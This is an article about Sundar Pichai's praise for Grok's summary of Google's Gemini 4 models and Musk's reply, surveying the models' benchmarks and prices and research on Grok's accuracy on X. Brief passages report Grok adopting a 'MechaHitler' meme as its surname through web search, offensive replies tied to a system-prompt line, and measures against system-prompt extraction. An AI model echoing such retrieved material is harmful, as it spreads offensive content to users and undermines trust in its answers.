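# Sundar Pichai's praise for Grok's summary of Google's AI models, and Elon Musk's reply

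## What was said on 13 November 2026

On 13 November 2026 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, complimented the chatbot Grok on its candid summary of Google's AI models. Grok is made by Elon Musk's AI company, a competitor of Google, and answers users publicly on the social network X. Musk replied, "Grok is a straight shooter."

The models in the summary belonged to Gemini 4, a generation that Google released in autumn 2026 and whose models are named after chemical elements. Google had released one of them, the lower-cost Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the day before, on 12 November, as Riley (2026) reported in *Google releases Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a lower-cost model said to outscore Argon*. Grok's summary came after that release, followed by Pichai's compliment and Musk's reply. Searches turned up neither the posts nor a news report of them, so the question that prompted the summary, the wording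 of the summary and the compliment, and the posting times are unknown.

The word "candid" may be a paraphrase rather than Pichai's own, and it leaves open whether Grok's summary was favourable to Google. A candid summary usually includes something unwelcome to its subject, so if this one listed weaknesses in Google's models, Pichai was accepting criticism graciously. But people also call praise candid when it comes from a source with no reason to flatter, such as a competitor's chatbot, and in that case Pichai was passing on a good review. The meaning of Musk's reply also depends on what the summary said. He had nothing to lose by vouching for criticism of Google, but if the summary was favourable, he was endorsing an answer that might send customers elsewhere.

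Musk's reply on 13 November praised his own product, but its friendly tone was not unusual for that autumn. He praised Google in other replies. He had answered Pichai's post about another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, with the word "impressive", according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's One-Word Response to Sundar Pichai's Post On New AI Model*. Later in November he wrote "Impressive work by Google", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Impressive work by Google’* (2026).

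### The two executives and their chatbots

Pichai has run Google since 2015 and its parent company, Alphabet, since 2019. He still held both posts in August 2026, when *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) set out changes for the teams of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Gemini is Google's name for both its family of AI models and the chatbot app that runs on them. The models are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Further training then turns them into assistants that answer questions and write code.

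Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and in 2022 he bought the social network Twitter, which became X the following year. In 2015 he helped found OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, partly because he worried that Google would dominate AI. He later fell out with OpenAI, and when Grok appeared, it was aimed mainly at OpenAI rather than Google. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk touts ‘real-time access to X’ as ‘massive advantage’*, described Grok as a rival to ChatGPT and recalled that Musk had threatened to sue Microsoft, OpenAI's backer, over the use of Twitter data to train AI.

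By 2026 the AI field had settled enough for journalists to profile its leaders as a group. *四位掌权者，四种命运* ("Four people in power, four fates", 2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, paired Sam Altman with ChatGPT, Dario Amodei with Anthropic's Claude, Musk with Grok and Pichai with Gemini. Musk and Pichai took part in the exchange of 13 November.

Grok dates from November 2023. Its name is a verb that the novelist Robert Heinlein coined, meaning to understand something completely. The Wikipedia article *Grok (chatbot)* lists apps for iPhones and Android phones, and links to X and to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. In the apps, as with other chatbots, a user types a question and reads the reply in private.

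Grok has its own account on X. When a user mentions @grok in a post, software sends the post and the surrounding conversation to the language model, and the account publishes the model's answer as a public reply. No employee drafts it. Grok's summary of Google's models was presumably published this way, which allowed Pichai to respond to it publicly and Musk to reply to him. If so, a user probably asked for the summary, and the wording of the request may have shaped it. Asking for "the honest truth" about a product tends to produce a blunter answer than asking for an overview.

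Grok's connection to X was also useful that day because Grok could hardly have learned in training about a model that Google had released the day before. A language model learns from text that its maker collected before training ended, often months before release. Anything the summary said about Hydrogen must have come from the user's own post or from posts and web pages that Grok looked up when it answered. Musk had advertised this ability from the start. The phrase "real-time access to X" in the title of Mollman's article is Musk's, and he called this access a "massive advantage".

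### Who owns Grok

Musk founded xAI, the company that built Grok, in 2023. In March 2025 xAI took over X, so the chatbot and the network it posts on had the same owner. Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in early 2026. The Information's *Musk Restructures xAI Team Amid Senior Departures, SpaceX Merger* covered the staff upheaval around that time.

The company's name is harder to establish than its ownership. A copy of the Wikipedia article *Grok (chatbot)* whose newest listed release dates from November 2025 gives the developer as xAI. In August 2026 the keywords on the profile from 钛媒体 read "SpaceXAI (formerly xAI)", although its introduction still put "xAI" next to Musk's name. A technology newsletter of 13 October, *‘Rough and Tumble’ in AI. Google, SpaceXSI & AI Evaluators. ARD #183* (Parekh, 2026), used "SpaceXSI" in its title and described Musk as "renaming, rebundling and repricing", with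 a single X subscription that cost between $8 and $200 a month. SpaceXSI is thus the most likely name for Grok's maker on 13 November, but the source is a newsletter rather than a company document.

Musk was endorsing his own product when he said "Grok is a straight shooter." He controls the company that both trains Grok and runs the network where it posts.

### Three terms

AI models read and write text in units called tokens, which are often parts of words, and companies price the use of their models by the token. In English, a token averages roughly three-quarters of a word. Companies also measure a model's popularity by the number of tokens it processes. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk praises Google Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Neon, which Google launched after the exchange, had processed 100 trillion tokens within about two weeks through Google's APIs, which other companies'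 software uses to send work to a model. That many tokens is on the order of 75 trillion words.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as math or programming problems, that people use to score and compare models. A headline about one model "outscoring" another, such as Riley's, normally refers to benchmark scores.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot before any user's message. Users ordinarily don't see it, but it can set the chatbot's tone, rule out topics or steer its choice of sources. xAI, which makes Grok, has therefore already influenced its answers about Google's models. Outsiders can sometimes read the instructions. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, available on a $300-a-month plan, had measures to stop it from revealing its system prompt, unlike the regular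 Grok 4. Willison found this notable because Igor Babuschkin, then a senior engineer at xAI, had earlier presented openness about system prompts as a good thing, in a post that has since disappeared.

### What "straight shooter" could mean

In American English a straight shooter is a person who speaks honestly and plainly. Musk had long promoted Grok for a similar quality. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok had fewer guardrails than some of its competitors, and that Musk said this made it a "maximally truth-seeking AI". A year later IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'* described Musk as promoting an AI that gave straight answers without sugarcoating. So his reply to Pichai repeated an old sales pitch, this time prompted by the head of a competing company.

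The phrase covers several virtues that nobody needs to separate when describing a colleague, but separating them helps with a chatbot because each requires different evidence.

A reader could check the accuracy of much of Grok's summary by comparing release dates, prices per token and benchmark scores with what Google and independent testers had published. The summary's tone doesn't show whether it is accurate. According to IBTimes UK, Musk's critics objected that bold answers are no improvement if they are less safe or accurate. The same article quoted an X user who preferred the answer from a competing model, Claude Opus 4.6, calling it the "most factual and balanced", and thought Grok's answer read as if it were written by someone looking for a fight.

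Candour means saying what is true even when the listener or the speaker's owner would not welcome it. Pichai was the listener on 13 November, and could judge only how Grok handled Google. There is at least some early evidence of how Grok handles Musk. Fortune found that it had produced answers for some users saying that Musk "spreads lies".

An impartial chatbot would judge rival products by the same standard as its maker's own. A single summary of Google's models, however good, cannot show whether Grok does this, because a chatbot could describe Gemini and its faults truthfully and still go easy on its maker's models. Somebody would have to ask Grok for the same kind of summary of Grok and compare the two answers.

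## Google's Gemini 4 models at the time

Without Grok's text, nobody can check its summary line by line, but it is possible to work out what a correct summary on 13 November had to contain and where a careless one would probably have gone wrong.

### What Pichai told investors in July

Before Gemini 4, Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship model, in June. It was still testing that model with partners in late July, according to IT之家's *皮查伊驳斥谷歌AI落后论调，透露Gemini 4将近乎按月迭代* (2026), a Chinese report on Alphabet's quarterly earnings call. OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were releasing models faster, and some investors wondered whether Google was falling behind.

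On the call, JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked whether Gemini was still competitive and why new models took so long. Pichai replied that Google's models were at the frontier (among the most capable in the world) and still led in many respects. He conceded that coding needed work, including agentic coding, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a programming job over many steps. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*, also reported that Pichai conceded this but rejected the idea that Google was losing.

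Southern (2026) reported in *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier* that Pichai also told investors Google needed Gemini 4 for the next frontier. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that Google was already there, though he may have been thinking of different products. IT之家 noted that he spent less time explaining the delay to 3.5 Pro than praising Flash, Google's line of cheaper and faster models. He asked investors to wait for the top-of-the-range models. He described Gemini 4 as a very ambitious project, said that Google was training a larger model, and told Ross Sandler of Barclays that new Gemini 4 models would come out almost monthly.

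Pichai had to prove that Google could still build a model as good as the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Sales were not the problem, as Google's cloud revenue had grown 82 percent in a year, to $24.8 billion, according to *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (Haranas, 2026).

### An outside yardstick that moved

Companies choose which benchmark results to announce, so outside tests are better evidence than launch posts. Most of the outside figures for Gemini 4 come from one benchmarking firm, Artificial Analysis, which combines test results into a single score called the Intelligence Index. Its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists nine tests, grouped under knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

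The firm changed the index in the middle of Google's releases. Argon came out under version 4.3, which had ten tests. Version 5 appeared on 27 October, one day before Carbon, with two new tests and three upgraded ones. For the first time, most of the index used private data, so models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. The same Argon model scored 53 on the old version and 50 on the new one.

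A change like this can easily mislead a chatbot that looks things up as it answers. At launch, Google reported a score of 51 for Hydrogen on the new version. If Grok had taken Argon's 53 from a September article and Hydrogen's 51 from a November one, it would have concluded that Argon was ahead, based on two correct scores that weren't comparable.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google introduced Argon on 30 September, at first only to members of its Fairwind Program, a group of vetted cybersecurity defenders. Paying developers got access on 13 October, as Riley reported. Subscribers to Google's Pro and Ultra plans also got it then, but users of the free version of Gemini did not. Google recommended Argon for long and advanced tasks.

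Its standard price was $4 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $20 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). Google halved both prices as a launch offer.

Google said that Argon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 on coding, cybersecurity, science, finance and law. Parekh compared this claim with the Intelligence Index, where Argon scored 53, tied with Astra and Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56. Both can be true, because Google's claim covered particular subjects and the index is an average. But at least one outside result on coding went against Google's claim. Argon scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done by typing commands into a computer, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 64%, Opus 5.5 60% and Astra 59%.

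Argon was still a big step for Google. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the company's previous model above the Flash line, had scored 30 on the same version of the index and about 4% on the same coding test. Google released no other model above the Flash line between that one and Argon, so Gemini 3.5 Pro had not come out by the end of September. Argon also came first on AutomationBench-AA, one of the knowledge-work tests, with 78% against 71% for Sonnet 5.5.

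Argon's most distinctive strength was that it seldom made things up. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which a model may decline to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. Argon's rate was 15%, against 51% for Astra. Out of 100 questions, Argon answered about 50 correctly, got 7 or 8 wrong, and declined about 42. Astra answered 63 correctly, but it declined far fewer and got about 19 wrong. The test subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the two models finished almost level, at 42 and 43.

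Argon also used more output tokens than Astra, averaging 62,000 per task in the index compared with Astra's 27,000. At the launch discount, an average task cost $1.99 on Argon and $3.26 on Astra, but at the standard price it would cost $3.98 on Argon. Artificial Analysis tested Argon before the public could use it and listed no speed for it. Its *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* page ranked the model eighth of 223.

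### Gemini 4 Carbon

Carbon followed on 28 October, again for Fairwind members first. Google described Carbon as its strongest frontier model and suggested using it for the hardest debugging, science and security work. NDTV said the model focused on cybersecurity and reported Google's claim that it was much better at finding software vulnerabilities and writing secure code. Google opened Carbon to paying developers and to subscribers of Ultra, its most expensive plan, on 10 November, three days before Pichai's compliment. If Grok used an article from the end of October, it would therefore have read that the public could not use Carbon, which was true at the time.

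Gemini 4 Carbon had the same token prices and temporary discount as Argon, and it was clearly better. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave it 59 on version 5 of the index, nine points above Argon and the highest score of any model at the time. It came first on four of the nine tests.

Google still trailed in coding, but the gap had become small. To test coding agents, Artificial Analysis runs each model in a program that lets it edit files and execute commands. Carbon scored 59 in Google's program, Antigravity, and Opus 5.5 scored 62 in Anthropic's Claude Code. If Grok's summary listed coding as a weakness of Google's, it was right on 13 November. Pichai had already acknowledged that weakness to investors in July.

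Carbon did worse on AA-Briefcase, a test of office-style work that rates models by comparing their output. It scored 1609, 126 points higher than Argon, but remained behind several competitors, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (1678), Meta's Muse Wonder (1659) and Grok 4.7 (1638).

Carbon was also slow, at about 57 output tokens per second and 36 minutes for an average task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

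An average task cost $7.76 on Carbon at standard prices, compared with $10.04 on Opus 5.5 and $6.25 on Astra. On 13 November, Google's discount still applied and lowered Carbon's cost to about $3.88, the lowest of the three. A summary based on the standard figure from a chart would have wrongly presented Carbon as more expensive than Astra at that time.

Looking up Carbon's hallucination rate could also have misled Grok. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) described Carbon as the frontier model least likely to hallucinate, which was true only in comparison with other companies' models. On an updated version of AA-Omniscience, Carbon's rate was 11%, far below the 50% for both Opus 5.5 and Astra, but Argon's was 4%. 58% of Carbon's answers were correct, against 48% of Argon's, but Carbon guessed wrong more often when it didn't have the answer.

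### Gemini 4 Hydrogen

Google released Hydrogen on 12 November and skipped the stage with security defenders. Anyone could use it that day, including people with the free Gemini app, and Google also added it to its search engine. It was the only Gemini 4 model with a free tier, according to Digital Matters' *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Is Generally Available* (2026). Argon and Carbon required payment, but most people who read Grok's reply on X could have tried Hydrogen at once.

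Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, presented Gemini 4 Hydrogen as a model for routine work, calling it "our daily driver for agentic workflows" in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026). HelenTech's *Google、新 AI モデル「Gemini 4 Hydrogen」を発表* (2026), a Japanese report on the launch, explained that Google advised reserving Carbon or Argon for decisions about a system's design and for bugs with no obvious cause, and using Hydrogen to write the code, run the tests and check the changes. Google also added a feature to Antigravity that switches between Hydrogen and Carbon during a job. In Google's own tests, this came close to Carbon's success rate while using 24% less of a subscriber's quota.

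Hydrogen cost $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. Reporters gave these prices on launch day, and Google Cloud lists the same ones.

Most of the performance figures circulating on 13 November came from Google, and most compared Hydrogen with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheap model Google had released in September. Hydrogen finished tasks 2.5 times faster than 3.8 Flash at the default setting, and it made less than a fifth as many unsupported claims. It scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, compared with 18.2% for 3.8 Flash. These gains over Google's own cheap model are large, but they are little guide to how Hydrogen compared with other companies' models. Google also provided some rankings against other companies. HelenTech listed first place on a benchmark of tax work (52.3%), shared first place in legal research (55.8%) and fifth place on Agent Arena, a live ranking of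 agents.

Argon and Hydrogen both have a published score of 57% on Terminal-Bench. An outside tester measured Argon's score using version 4.0, while Google measured Hydrogen's using version 4.1, so the matching scores are no basis for calling the two models equal at command-line work.

Google's headline claim was that Hydrogen outscored Argon on the Intelligence Index, 51 to 50. The index is independent, but Google reported the result itself on launch day, and Digital Matters advised readers to treat it as a vendor's claim until their own tests agreed. Argon's score is easy to confirm, because the outside test of Carbon had already put Argon at 50 and Carbon at 59. Hydrogen could reach 54 at a new setting called xhigh, which makes the model reason for longer before it answers. *Gemini 4 Hydrogen vs Claude Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026) compared that 54 with 58 for Opus 5.5, which cost $4 and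 $20 per million tokens.

Hydrogen's main weakness was its high token consumption. LeMagIT's *IA : Gemini 4 Hydrogen pèche (lui aussi) par gourmandise* (2026), a French trade report, judged the model a good replacement for 3.8 Flash that came close to Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but found that it used too many tokens. The report attributed this to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but added that this reasoning had become easier to read. LeMagIT published the report on 16 November, three days after Grok's summary, so Grok could not have used it.

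### How the cheaper model came out ahead

Google can sell a better model for less because the price of a token depends mostly on how much computing the model needs to produce it and on what the company decides to charge, neither of which directly measures how good the answers are.

Google had not said how large the Gemini 4 models were. Hydrogen's low price and high speed suggest that it is smaller than Argon. A small model can catch up with a larger one from six weeks earlier if training methods have improved since, and AI companies commonly train small models on the output of large ones. A small model can also make up for its size by reasoning at greater length. Longer reasoning gave Hydrogen its three extra points at xhigh and perhaps some of its score at the default setting.

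Google charges for reasoning tokens as output, so longer reasoning costs more. On 13 November, Argon's discounted prices were one-third higher than Hydrogen's for both input and output. If Hydrogen needed a third more tokens than Argon for the same job, the job would cost the same on either model. Once the discount ended, Argon would cost about 2.7 times as much per token, so Hydrogen could use up to about 2.7 times as many tokens before it cost more. Hydrogen was therefore cheaper per token, but only probably cheaper for a finished piece of work.

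The one-point lead was also too small to mean much, because the index averages nine different tests and the gap is rounded. Argon still had the lower hallucination rate of the two frontier models, which matters to anyone who needs a model to give no answer rather than a wrong one. A careful summary would have put Hydrogen about level with Argon overall, without calling it the better model for every purpose.

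Even so, Hydrogen weakened the case for Argon. Hydrogen was roughly as strong as Argon at a lower token price, while Carbon was much stronger at the same price as Argon. Google's remaining argument for Argon was that it used fewer tokens than Carbon on most advanced tasks. But in the outside test, an average task cost only slightly less on Argon ($7.68) than on Carbon ($7.76) at standard prices.

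Readers cannot tell the models' order of strength from their names. Of the elements Google had used as names, hydrogen is the lightest and argon the heaviest, but the strongest of the three models on sale that day was named after carbon, which lies between them in weight.

### What one job cost

To compare the prices, suppose a company gives an agent a job that uses 2 million input tokens and 0.4 million output tokens. The agent would read around 1.5 million English words and write 300,000, and most of the written words would probably be reasoning that nobody will look at. An agent that rereads the same files at every step can reach these totals quickly.

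On Hydrogen, the input costs 2 × $1.50 = $3 and the output costs 0.4 × $7.50 = $3, for a total of $6. The table shows the cost of the same job on other models, using Google Cloud's standard worldwide prices and the Opus 5.5 price from Aleinikov.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December | $0.75 / $3.75 | $3 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 / $7.50 | $6 |
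| Gemini 4 Argon or Carbon, until 30 November | $2 / $10 | $8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, released after the exchange | $3 / $15 | $12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon or Carbon, from 1 December | $4 / $20 | $16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $16 |

On the day of the exchange, choosing Hydrogen over Carbon saved $2 on this job, and from December it would save $10. Hydrogen was the cheapest Gemini 4 model, but 3.8 Flash, another recent Google model, was cheaper because it was half price until the end of the year.

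The table assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, which the outside tests show is unrealistic. It also leaves out smaller charges and savings. Google charges much less for input that a customer sends repeatedly and stores with the company, and about 10% more for work done in a region the customer chooses. From 13 November itself, Google could also bill customers for answers longer than 32,000 tokens even if the request timed out.

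### Neon and the range in December

The range Grok described was out of date by 18 November, five days after the exchange, when Artificial Analysis reported the release of Gemini 4 Neon. Grok's summary would not be wrong to omit that model, since any mention of it would have been a rumour or an invention. Google had by then released four models in seven weeks, faster than the monthly pace Pichai had promised.

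Neon scored 61 on the index at its xhigh setting, while Carbon's score had risen slightly to 60. An average task cost $6.44 with Neon, about 17% less than with Carbon at standard prices, and took 21 minutes, compared with Carbon's 36. Neon generated more tokens than Carbon, so the saving came entirely from its lower token price. More reasoning didn't always improve Neon's results. On GDP.pdf, a test of visual reasoning, it scored 33.4% at high but 28.0% at xhigh.

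Neon also addressed the weakness in coding that Pichai had named in July. By 18 November the firm's coding scores had dropped for all models, probably because it had replaced one of the tests. On the new scale, Neon scored 59, Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each scored 58, and Carbon scored 55. Google trailed Anthropic in coding when Grok wrote its summary, but it was doubtful that this was still true five days later.

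Neon ranked third on the index when it came out, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. Carbon had been first on 28 October but had since lost the overall lead, so a mid-November summary that called it the top model in the world needed to give the date of that ranking.

Discounts on two older models, Argon and Carbon, ended in December. Both then cost more per token than Neon and Hydrogen, and scored lower than Neon. Google's range was effectively Neon for demanding work and Hydrogen for everyday tasks.

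### What an accurate summary needed

A reply on X is short, and leaving something out of it is not a mistake. A summary of Google's models on 13 November did have to agree with these facts:

- Google had released three Gemini 4 models: Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen.
- Carbon was the strongest, with 59 on the Intelligence Index at its launch, and had been open to paying users since 10 November.
- Hydrogen was one day old, free to try, and roughly level with Argon at its default setting. Its score of 54 required the xhigh setting.
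- Hydrogen cost $1.50 and $7.50 per million tokens. Argon and Carbon cost $2 and $10 until the end of the month, then twice that.
- Argon and Carbon had unusually low hallucination rates, and Argon's was the lowest.
- Carbon was slow and still slightly behind Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent.

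## Accuracy: how Grok answers on X and how often it is right

Grok usually answers a post on X within about a minute, so the accuracy of its summary of Google's models depended largely on what it found in a quick search. Researchers have tested Grok mostly on news and political claims rather than on descriptions of AI products. But several of these tests used Grok's public replies on X, and the summary was presumably such a reply.

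### From a tag to a reply

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 requests to Grok and its replies from March to May 2025, the first months in which X users could tag the chatbot. About 80% of the requests came in existing threads, where users were reacting to somebody else's post. Users asked for information in 37% of cases and asked Grok to verify a claim in 18%. A request to summarize Google's models would probably have counted as a request for information.

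Software then sends the model the conversation and the system prompt. Grok's maker, which calls itself SpaceXAI on the code-sharing site GitHub, publishes prompts there for its chat assistant and for the @grok bot on X. In May 2025 the prompt for tagged replies included the line "You are extremely skeptical," according to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. Such an instruction might make the model more careful with a company's claims about its own product, but it can't give it independent test results that nobody has published yet.

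Nobody outside the company can be sure that the published prompts are the ones in use. In July 2025, Willison noticed that the published history was missing a line blamed for a series of offensive replies. The company was updating the published prompts by hand at the time.

The next step is retrieval, or looking up posts or web pages while answering. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), a Chinese copy of the prompts, shows that the Grok 3 chat assistant could read X posts, user profiles and links, and search X and the web when it needed current information. Other chatbots also search the web, but Columbia Journalism Review noted that Grok's direct connection to X set it apart.

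In retrieval, a search program finds posts and pages that seem relevant, and software adds their text to the model's input. The model then writes an answer that draws on this text and its training. This process doesn't guarantee that the pages are accurate. In July 2025, xAI gave an example of retrieval going wrong, which Willison repeated. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

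Finally, the model writes a short answer and the Grok account posts it. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 posts from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok to check a claim. The median reply took 59 seconds. Grok named or linked to a source in only 30% of its answers. It referred vaguely to reports or searches in another 60% and gave a verdict without any evidence in the remaining 10%. If Grok's summary of Google's models, like most of these answers, did not name or link to a source, a reader who saw a wrong price could not have told whether Grok took it from an outdated page or made it up.

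It is also unclear which model wrote the summary. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reported that the model handling Grok's work on X in June 2026 had 0.5 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The model behind Grok 4.5 was three times as large. The company has since released newer versions, including Grok 4.7 in September (Deutscher, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, 2026). The bot on X may have switched to one of them by 13 November. If it had not, test scores for the newest Grok would be a poor guide to the accuracy of the bot's public replies.

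### A model released the day before

Musk said in June that his company would release newly trained models every month for the rest of the year, but even the newest would have had to search for information about Hydrogen.

When a chatbot answers a question about an older subject, its training provides a rough check on what it retrieves. If a web page gave the wrong year for the first iPhone, a model trained on thousands of correct pages would probably not repeat the mistake. Grok had no such training on Hydrogen. Its training on Google's earlier models could even have caused errors, such as presenting an older Gemini model as the current flagship.

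The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked Grok about a claim concerning Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and Grok attributed a remark to him that he had not made. After Full Fact published an article on the claim, Grok got that part right but said that Mamdani was not the mayor. He had taken office in January 2026, so the second error may have come from older training text.

Most of the figures in launch-day pages came from Google, so ten pages that give the same benchmark score may all have copied it from a single company post. A chatbot that treats them as ten confirmations will be too confident. A careful summary would attribute the score, with "Google reports a score of 51" instead of "Hydrogen scores 51", because the attributed version was accurate on 13 November even if later tests showed that Google had measured the score incorrectly.

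Company pages are the best source for some facts, such as prices and release dates, but a weak source for how a product compares with its rivals. Grok often cites commercial sources, such as retailers, banks and consulting firms. When the evaluation company Forum AI tested four chatbots on news questions, 74% of Grok's answers cited at least one commercial source, compared with just over 45% of answers across all four. In one example from Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, Grok and Claude both cited an online ammunition seller in answering a question about liberals' views on gun regulation.

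According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a working paper by Wack found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were few. A product launch is a milder case, since Google's announcement was presumably one-sided rather than false. Better sources can also improve an answer quickly. When Full Fact questioned the chatbots again after publishing its own articles, Grok corrected several of its mistakes, in some cases citing those articles. Grok would likewise have had more independent reporting to draw on if a user had asked about Hydrogen a week after its release.

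### How often Grok agrees with fact-checkers

The most direct evidence on Grok's public replies is *@Grok Is This True?*, a paper by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand that compares Grok's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. In an early version, based on 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. A later version used 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. Wack and Warren report that Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time in that version, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3%.

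The 42% figure measures how often Grok disagreed with professional fact-checkers, which is not the same as how often it was wrong. The fact-checkers disagreed with one another almost as often, so many of the posts must have been hard to judge. Some of the disagreements are also only a matter of degree. In the early version, Grok and a similar bot from the AI search company Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts both had rated, but one called a post true and the other false in just 13.6% of cases. On the later figures, Grok was about as close to a typical fact-checker as a second fact-checker would be, though with 188 posts the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way.

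The early version also found that Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often through its API than in its replies on X. The bot on X may have run on a smaller model or searched less, but the comparison does not show why the results differed. Tests through the API may therefore overstate Grok's accuracy on X.

Wack and Warren checked whether Grok's verdicts were reasonable, although measuring its accuracy was not their aim. Of the posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true, so it was not simply confirming or rejecting whatever users asked about. When the researchers gave a sample of the posts to a Perplexity model, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding posts it could not resolve. This is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because two AI systems that search the same web can make the same mistakes.

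Judgments by X's users supported the same conclusion. Volunteers in Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections to posts, wrote notes flagging as misleading 25% of the posts that Grok had judged false, compared with 10% of those it had judged true. Some volunteers may have read Grok's answer before writing their notes, so the notes are not an entirely independent check.

### Errors in news answers and images

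Forum AI's test is closer to what Grok had to do on 13 November because it involved checking the whole answer for errors instead of grading a single verdict. The company gave Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 3,136 prompts about politics, the economy and other news. It scored the answers with AI judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. The judges found at least one factual error in 43% of Grok's answers, 41% of Claude's, 25% of Gemini's and 9% of ChatGPT's.

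The test does not identify the version of Grok, and since the judges sometimes differed from the experts, the true figures could be higher or lower. On finance and markets, 37% of Grok's answers failed. Forum AI describes typical mistakes across the chatbots that few readers would notice, such as a stock price off by a few dollars or a date off by one day. Errors of this kind are a concern for anyone summarizing prices and benchmark scores.

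Chatbots did better at rejecting outright falsehoods. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six chatbots, including Grok, 30 questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed the false story was true. On average, the six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, which is only a rough guide to Grok's own accuracy.

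Full Fact focused on false claims circulating in Britain. Starting in February 2026, it asked Grok 4, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a question about each claim it was checking, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. It listed Grok in 26 of them. Grok said, for example, that an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances was real, and that a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv.

These results are only limited evidence against the accuracy of a Grok summary of AI models. Full Fact did not publish how many questions it asked, so an error rate cannot be calculated, and 22 of Grok's 26 errors concerned images or videos. OpenAI responded to ChatGPT's errors by objecting that the testers had sent links to social media posts instead of the image and video files, which may have made Grok's task harder too. But Grok also made mistakes about written claims, such as wrongly stating that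 the party Reform UK had not said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales.

### Results for older versions

Two widely reported tests from 2025 were much less favorable to Grok. In March, Columbia Journalism Review published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a test of eight AI search tools by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave each tool an excerpt from every article, for 1,600 queries in all, according to Search Engine Land. Each tool had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Grok 3 gave incorrect information in 94% of its answers, the highest error rate of the eight, and Perplexity had the lowest at 37%, according to Government Technology.

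This test measured whether a tool could trace a passage to its source. A chatbot can fail at that and still describe the news correctly, so the 94% does not measure the share of Grok's statements that were false, even for Grok 3.

In June 2025 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, an analysis of about 130,000 posts. Roughly a third of them answered requests to verify claims about the war, according to Euronews (2025). The researchers collected more than 300 of Grok's replies about one AI-generated video of a bombed airport. Grok described the video as probably showing real damage in some replies and as probably not authentic in others, sometimes only minutes apart, NPR reported.

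Grok has gone through several versions since then. In November 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4.1 hallucinated about 4% of the time in the company's own tests, down from about 12% for Grok 4 Fast (Particle.news, *xAI Rolls Out Grok 4.1 Free to All Users*). ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examined Grok's replies that mentioned the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh during the 2026 war with Iran, and found that some were accurate and cited professional fact-checkers. But in Full Fact's trial, which covered the same war, Grok 4 still mistook fake images for real ones.

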